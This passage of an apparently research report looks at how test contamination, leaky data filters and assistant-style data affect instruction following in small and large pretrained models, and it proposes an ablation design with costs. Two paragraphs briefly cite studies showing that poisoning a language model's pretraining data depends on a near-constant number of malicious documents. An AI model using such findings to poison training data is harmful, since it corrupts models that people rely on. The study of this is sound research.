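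The number of distinct items also matters. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million of them scored no better than guessing. When the researchers kept only 720,000 biographies and repeated them more often to fill the same share, the model scored 39.8%. With 800,000, it scored only 1.2%. Two corpora that are each 1% instruction data could therefore have very different effects on a small model if one repeats a few tasks and the other covers many.

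### The same contamination at 1 and 8 billion parameters

Test-set contamination, where a test's questions and answers get into the training data, allows a more direct comparison between model sizes. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens. They then branched off contaminated versions whose training data included 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation test examples. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

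When the training data contained both the original sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to about 9 points at 1 billion parameters and up to 30 at 8 billion. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. Both models were trained on the same amount and share of contaminated text, so the difference comes from model size. An estimate based only on the 1-billion-parameter model would have been far too low for the 8-billion-parameter one.

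The factor of 2.5 is approximate. Kocyigit and colleagues warn that a BLEU point means different things at different levels of translation quality, and the difference between model sizes was smaller with another measure. They used one starting point and one data order for each size. They also say the trend may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters.

Most of the gain also came from memorizing particular sentences. The gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated tests than on the next year's tests, which the models had not seen. Assistant-style data rarely contains the exact requests in a researcher's test, so the results of ablating it depend much more on general skill, and the effect may grow less with model size.

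In three languages missing from the rest of the corpus, contamination had almost no effect. Even with 100 copies in training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored below 2 points when translating from Yoruba or Wolof into English. The added examples seem to help only when the model already has some grasp of the material. If the same is true of requests and replies, assistant-style data may do little for a model too weak to carry out the task. That would be another reason for a null result in a small ablation.

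Copies spread throughout training raised the final score more than copies concentrated at any one point, even late in training. An ablation limited to the decay phase might therefore underestimate the effect of chatbot transcripts.

### When the corpus grows as well

In practice a larger model trains on more text, which dilutes a fixed number of contaminated examples. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the benefit of contamination rises with parameters and falls with training tokens. When both grew in proportion, seeing a test question once could still raise accuracy on it by as much as 3 percentage points. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable result for malicious documents in pretraining data. Their effect depended on their number rather than their share of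 the data, and a given number had similar effects on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Those results roughly match the nearly constant number of appearances that Gu and colleagues' exponent implies. They suggest that if a small ablation uses the same *share* of assistant-style data as the large run, its contaminated arm has too little of that data. In the example, 0.1% is 100 million tokens for the small model and 15 billion for the large one.

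The agreement may not hold when developers train a model far longer than usual for its size. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that fresh data dilutes the contaminated data and weakens its effect, and that larger models lose the advantage more readily in such long runs. However, the models compared have only 34 and 93 million parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also finds that models partly forget contaminated examples as training continues, though examples repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect at the end.

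### What filtered models still learn

Experiments that filter a subject out of pretraining test the leakage problem more directly. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. The models became noticeably better at predicting Spanish even when the filter missed only a little of it. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers, but this experiment is a much harsher test than the filter example because more than half of the original text was Spanish. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish left a corpus that was about 1.5% Spanish.

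Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence against that argument. They filtered medical text out of a web corpus and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, this factor was about 30 when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed individual medical words and phrases. Both factors grew with model size, although the filters were imperfect throughout. This suggests that a small ablation would underestimate the gap between the clean and contaminated arms.

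The trend may not continue in larger models. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest of these runs had only about 30 times as much text as the smallest, compared with 150 times in the filter example. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a removed ability from the few samples that get past the filter, or from examples in the prompt. They also note that GPT-2, trained on English pages with occasional bits of French, could produce some basic French when prompted with examples. A news article that quotes a chatbot's answer could similarly expose a model to a little assistant text, and a filter that judges whole documents might well keep it.

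Leaked text can have a large effect if it comes late. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers after pretraining to match the unfiltered model's loss on them. The filter leaves ten times as much text in the small clean arm, but that text is spread across the whole run.

Filtering also changes the rest of the corpus, which affects small and large models differently. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that keeping only the best-matching 3% of documents worked best with little compute, but lighter filtering overtook it as compute increased. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, suggests that with enough compute and limited data, not filtering works best. If a filter for assistant-style text also removes a lot of ordinary text, models trained on the filtered data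 could look good when small and poor when large, even if the assistant-style text itself had no effect.

### How far this applies to assistant data

None of these experiments tested ordinary assistant-style data. The closest experiment is in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, where Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Documents formatted as chats made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, the same amount as in the small contaminated arm. They report that a model did not learn to chat coherently from this amount. But they had designed the documents to corrupt the model, and many of the replies were useless as examples of how an assistant should answer, so a model might have learned more from the same amount of genuine transcripts.

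If assistant-style data behaves like the sources in these experiments, the text that filters miss could also make results from filtered models appear to support the view that instruction following requires scale. Suppose filtered models fail at 1 billion parameters and succeed at 70 billion. The larger model may have learned to follow instructions from human text, or the 150 million tokens that its filter missed may have made up more than the critical share of its data. Training contaminated models at both sizes would not show which explanation is right, because they could succeed at both sizes in either case.

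## Experimental designs that stay informative in small models

Researchers can avoid leaky filters by building the clean corpus only from web pages older than ChatGPT, though they would still have to search those pages for instruction datasets published before then. The experiment's design has to deal separately with models too small to score above the floor.

### A ladder of sizes

If researchers train both arms at several sizes, they can fit a threshold and a slope to each arm and measure how far assistant-style data moves the whole curve.

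The table shows a ladder of four model sizes at 100 training tokens per parameter, with costs calculated at the earlier rate of one dollar per 1e18 FLOP. The last two columns use the same invented test, with thresholds of 1.3e22 FLOP for the clean arm and 5.6e20 FLOP for the contaminated arm.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Clean arm | Contaminated arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
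| 1B | 100B | 6.0e20 | $600 | 0.250 | 0.254 |
| 3B | 300B | 5.4e21 | $5,400 | 0.250 | 0.398 |
| 8B | 800B | 3.8e22 | $38,400 | 0.321 | 0.525 |
| 20B | 2T | 2.4e23 | $240,000 | 0.440 | 0.645 |

Training each size once in each arm would cost about $570,000, and the largest models account for 84% of that. They are hard to omit, because if the ladder stopped at 8 billion parameters, the clean arm would have only one score above the floor. That score would fit either an early threshold with slow improvement or a late threshold with fast improvement. With two such scores, each with a standard error of 1 point, the clean threshold can be estimated with a standard error of about 30%. The researchers could then see, as they couldn't from any single row, that assistant-style data has the same effect as roughly 23 times more compute.

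Checkpoints saved during training can provide more points for the curves. Snell and colleagues used them instead of separately trained models because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on a task. In an ablation, researchers would have to measure both arms' loss on the same held-out text, since losses on two different corpora aren't comparable.

Both arms also need well-chosen training settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the usual smooth relation between size and loss was invisible when the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings per size, and an accurate fit took 256. Larger models were more forgiving. The share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Most of the search can therefore happen in tiny models. On this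 ladder's ratio of tokens to parameters, trying 256 combinations in each arm at 134 million parameters would cost about $5,500. (The work concerns changes to the model, and its researchers expect experiments on data to need other techniques.)

They also recommend a few well-separated sizes over many similar ones, and warn against extrapolating far. Repeated fits to their small models agreed near the sizes tested but diverged widely beyond them. Grok 4 used about 2,000 times the compute of the largest model on this ladder, so the ladder can show whether the two curves are parallel or converging, but not what values they reach at frontier scale. If the clean arm scores at the floor at every size, the ladder gives only a lower limit on the threshold.

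### Detecting rare successes

A model that nearly always fails may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and that rate can differ between the arms. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu et al., 2023) measures such rates with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps writing answers, and a program checks each one, until r answers (1 or 2) have passed or the model has made about 100,000 attempts. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K.

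The researchers trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success on several tasks followed the formula

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted numbers. Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the largest would solve HumanEval problems 5.987% of the time, and the true figure was 5.990%. That was the best of four such forecasts. The worst, for guessing film titles from emoji, was 19% too high. All four reached only about 2.6 times further in compute.

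The estimate r/K is too high on average when successes are rare. With r = 1 and a true rate p, its average is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), so a true rate of 0.1% gives an average estimate of about 0.7%. The overestimate is proportionally larger at lower rates, which would make two arms look more alike than they are. Stopping at two successes and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids this bias.

Sampling takes much less compute than pretraining. Generating 100,000 replies of 100 tokens to each of 500 requests with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 1e19 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to train the model on 100 billion tokens.

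The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guesses are too often correct. It also needs a reliable way to check answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge open-ended replies, but a judge that wrongly passes one bad reply in 1,000 can't measure success rates much below 0.1%.

They tested the models on eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. On five tasks, success rose faster with model size than the formula predicts. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts. If few-shot instruction following behaves the same way, extrapolating from small clean models would underestimate the performance of large ones.

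### Ranking replies

Scoring models by the probability they assign to replies works even if they never succeed at the task, but the contaminated arm may assign high probability to assistant replies just because the style is familiar. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu et al., 2024) describes a test that largely avoids this problem. The model is given a request and two good replies, one written for a different request, and is scored on how often it assigns the higher probability to the right one, so guessing would score 50%.

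The base model Llama-2-7B ranked the right reply higher 80.4% of the time, and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 did so 74.5% of the time. Instruction-tuned versions did no better. But in direct comparisons of written replies, the base models beat the tuned versions only 2.4% and 4.7% of the time, respectively. The ranking test can therefore detect a link between requests and replies in a model that hardly ever writes a good reply.

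However, that link may be shallow, because a model can match a tiramisu recipe to a request for tiramisu by topic alone. A stricter test would include a wrong reply on the same topic, or a list of further questions, which base models often write instead of an answer. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that base models may rank text like these lists above both the matching and the mismatched reply.

### Forecasting a threshold by fine-tuning

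Snell and colleagues extrapolated from fine-tuned models to few-shot performance using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which still scored at the floor. The smallest sets of tuning data, often a few hundred examples, were among the most useful. The table shows how far ahead the forecasts extended.

| Test | Largest successful step in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 3.9× |
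| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× |

On MMLU, the forecasts failed when the largest model used for fitting was trained with less than about 1e22 FLOP, which is 17 times the compute of a typical academic ablation. On the ladder above, going from 8 to 20 billion parameters takes 6 times the compute, so even the best of these forecasts would not reach from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 20-billion-parameter one.

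The method has worked once on a comparison like an ablation. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on a different corpus, would rise above chance on MMLU before the first. This is only one pair of corpora and one test, but it shows that researchers can sometimes detect a shifted threshold before either arm of an experiment reaches it.

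A forecast closer to the frontier remains unverified because Meta never released a Llama 2 large enough to test it. All three sizes of Llama 2 scored near zero on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, and the method predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion).

For instruction following, extrapolating to zero tuning data would in principle remove the effect of the assistant-style data that tuning added. But Snell and colleagues note that tuning on many tasks at once with little data often fails to improve general ability, so the method may work better for a single exam than for the wide range of requests an assistant receives.

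Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. They measure how well a model predicts an expert's answer, then extrapolate those measures along a single training run. To rank finished reasoning models, they took the expert answers from other language models. In an ablation, model-written answers would favour the contaminated arm, so the answers should come from people.

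### Equal light tuning

Another option is to compare how much tuning each arm needs. Researchers could tune copies of each model on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, and record how many each arm needs before half its replies are acceptable. If the clean arm needs 300 and the contaminated arm 10, ordinary text has probably taught the clean arm most of the ability, because 300 examples are too few to teach much that is new.

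An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning, in which the model trains only on replies, without the requests that prompted them. It learns what a good reply looks like but gets no examples of how to fit one to a request.

The response-tuning experiments covered four base models, including Google's Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and people rated the models' replies to 805 requests. Before tuning, raters found 1% of the smaller Gemma's replies acceptable and 6% of the larger one's. After response tuning, the averages over three sets of replies were 84% and 90%. Training on complete request-reply pairs raised them to about 90% and 97%. Both Gemma models, even the one with 2 billion parameters, had therefore been close to following instructions before tuning, although they looked incapable.

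This doesn't show that human text was enough, because the developers of these four base models haven't disclosed their pretraining data. An and colleagues argue that the data can't have contained much text in their chat format, since the untuned models failed. But the models could have trained on requests and replies in other formats. An and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers say they included no such data. The response-tuned version beat the one tuned on pairs in 37% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

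Hewitt and colleagues found the same effect independently. When tuned on only the replies from LIMA's training set, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with a version tuned on the full instruction-reply pairs, and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7%. OLMo is the better evidence, although the web pages in its pretraining data may contain some transcripts.

Tuning can also raise scores without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) compared a model tuned on a small amount of instruction data with random guessing on classification tasks. The tuned model scored 43%, random guessing scored 42.6%, and the untuned model scored 30%. The untuned model probably lost points by writing answers that weren't among the options. Researchers should therefore compare each tuned model with a baseline that is given the answer format and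 nothing else.

### When tuning supplies the missing ingredient

Any tuning on assistant replies exposes the clean arm to some of the assistant data it is meant to lack. Leaving out the requests reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because the replies still come from assistants or from people writing like them.

Hewitt and colleagues went further and tuned models on a single narrow task. After training only on poems and their titles, Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons with the fully tuned version, up from 2.4% before. It could also write ordinary replies to requests unrelated to poetry. Training on mathematics problems worked about as well, but training on chess games had no such effect. Each poem in the training data followed an instruction to write it, so this was still a limited kind of instruction data.

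Their most useful experiment for an ablation used no tuning data. They adjusted Llama-2-7B's predictions with three handwritten rules, which slowly raise the probability of ending the reply, penalise repetition and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The model won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain no requests or replies, so the content of the model's replies must have come from pretraining. However, the researchers knew what good replies look like when they chose the rules. The result is also for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rules might not help one with 1 billion.

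An and colleagues also put a few sample replies in the prompt without the requests they answered, and the models did about as well as with full examples. This experiment leaves the weights unchanged and is close to the original question about few-shot prompts.

Researchers could test a clean model with these methods in the following order: the three rules, replies in the prompt, tuning on unedited human prose, response tuning, and finally complete pairs. The less assistant text a model needs before it follows instructions, the stronger the evidence that it learned to do so from ordinary text. Failure at the early steps would be harder to interpret, because the rules may be too crude for a weak model.

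### Positive controls

A positive control is a task that the clean arm is known to manage at the size tested. School science questions in the cloze format would work at about 2 billion parameters, since the clean Index-1.9B models scored more than 60% on ARC-Easy. The prompt also needs a control, such as a few examples of a simple pattern for the model to continue. If a model passes both and still fails to follow instructions, the failure is unlikely to come from a broken training run or a badly formatted prompt.

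Researchers also need to check that a model of that size can pass the main test, which they can do by training one on much more instruction data. If that model also fails, the test is too hard for its size, and a series of easier tasks could help. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work that uses simple tasks as early indicators of abilities that appear later.

### A proposed experiment

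Both arms would train models with 1, 3, 8 and 20 billion parameters on 100 tokens per parameter. The clean corpus would consist of web pages from before November 2022, including forum answers but excluding published instruction datasets. The contaminated arm would replace 1% of the tokens with varied instruction data, spread evenly through training.

Each arm would have ten runs at 1 billion parameters, five at 3 billion, three at 8 billion and one at 20 billion. Two smaller arms would serve as controls:

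- At 1 billion parameters, three runs with 20% instruction data would check that a model of this size can pass the test.
- At 3 billion, five runs would use the contaminated corpus with the requests deleted. If these models did as well as the contaminated arm, the benefit would come from the subject matter and style of the replies rather than from their pairing with requests.

Including the search for good settings, the compute would cost about $810,000. The single run at 20 billion is the weakest point, because an unlucky seed could make either arm fail near a threshold.

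The main measure would be success on 500 new requests after three worked examples on unrelated subjects. The requests must have replies that a program can check, such as a list of three European rivers in alphabetical order. The researchers would sample until two replies pass, up to 100,000 attempts. They would also check replies against the wrong requests to see how often a model passes by accident. The stricter version of the ranking test would be a second measure, and the researchers would use the three handwritten rules to see whether a failing clean model is close to success.

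| View | At 1B and 3B | At 8B and 20B | Fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments predict large models | One arm leads on rare successes and ranking | The same arm leads | Do not cross |
| Following instructions requires scale | Both arms pass the controls but almost never follow instructions | Both improve sharply | Similar thresholds |
| Assistant data lowers the scale needed | The contaminated arm succeeds and the clean arm does not | The clean arm begins to succeed too | Similar shapes, with the contaminated arm's threshold lower |

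The first and third views could both be right, since the contaminated arm might do better at every size even as the clean arm improves. The second and third differ more clearly, over whether the data changes the threshold.

The main question would remain open if the clean arm passed its controls but failed on instructions at every size, even with the handwritten rules. Ordinary text might be insufficient, or the threshold might lie above 2.4e23 FLOP. Testing a larger model, with 50 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, would cost $1.5 million per run and need far more text from before ChatGPT.
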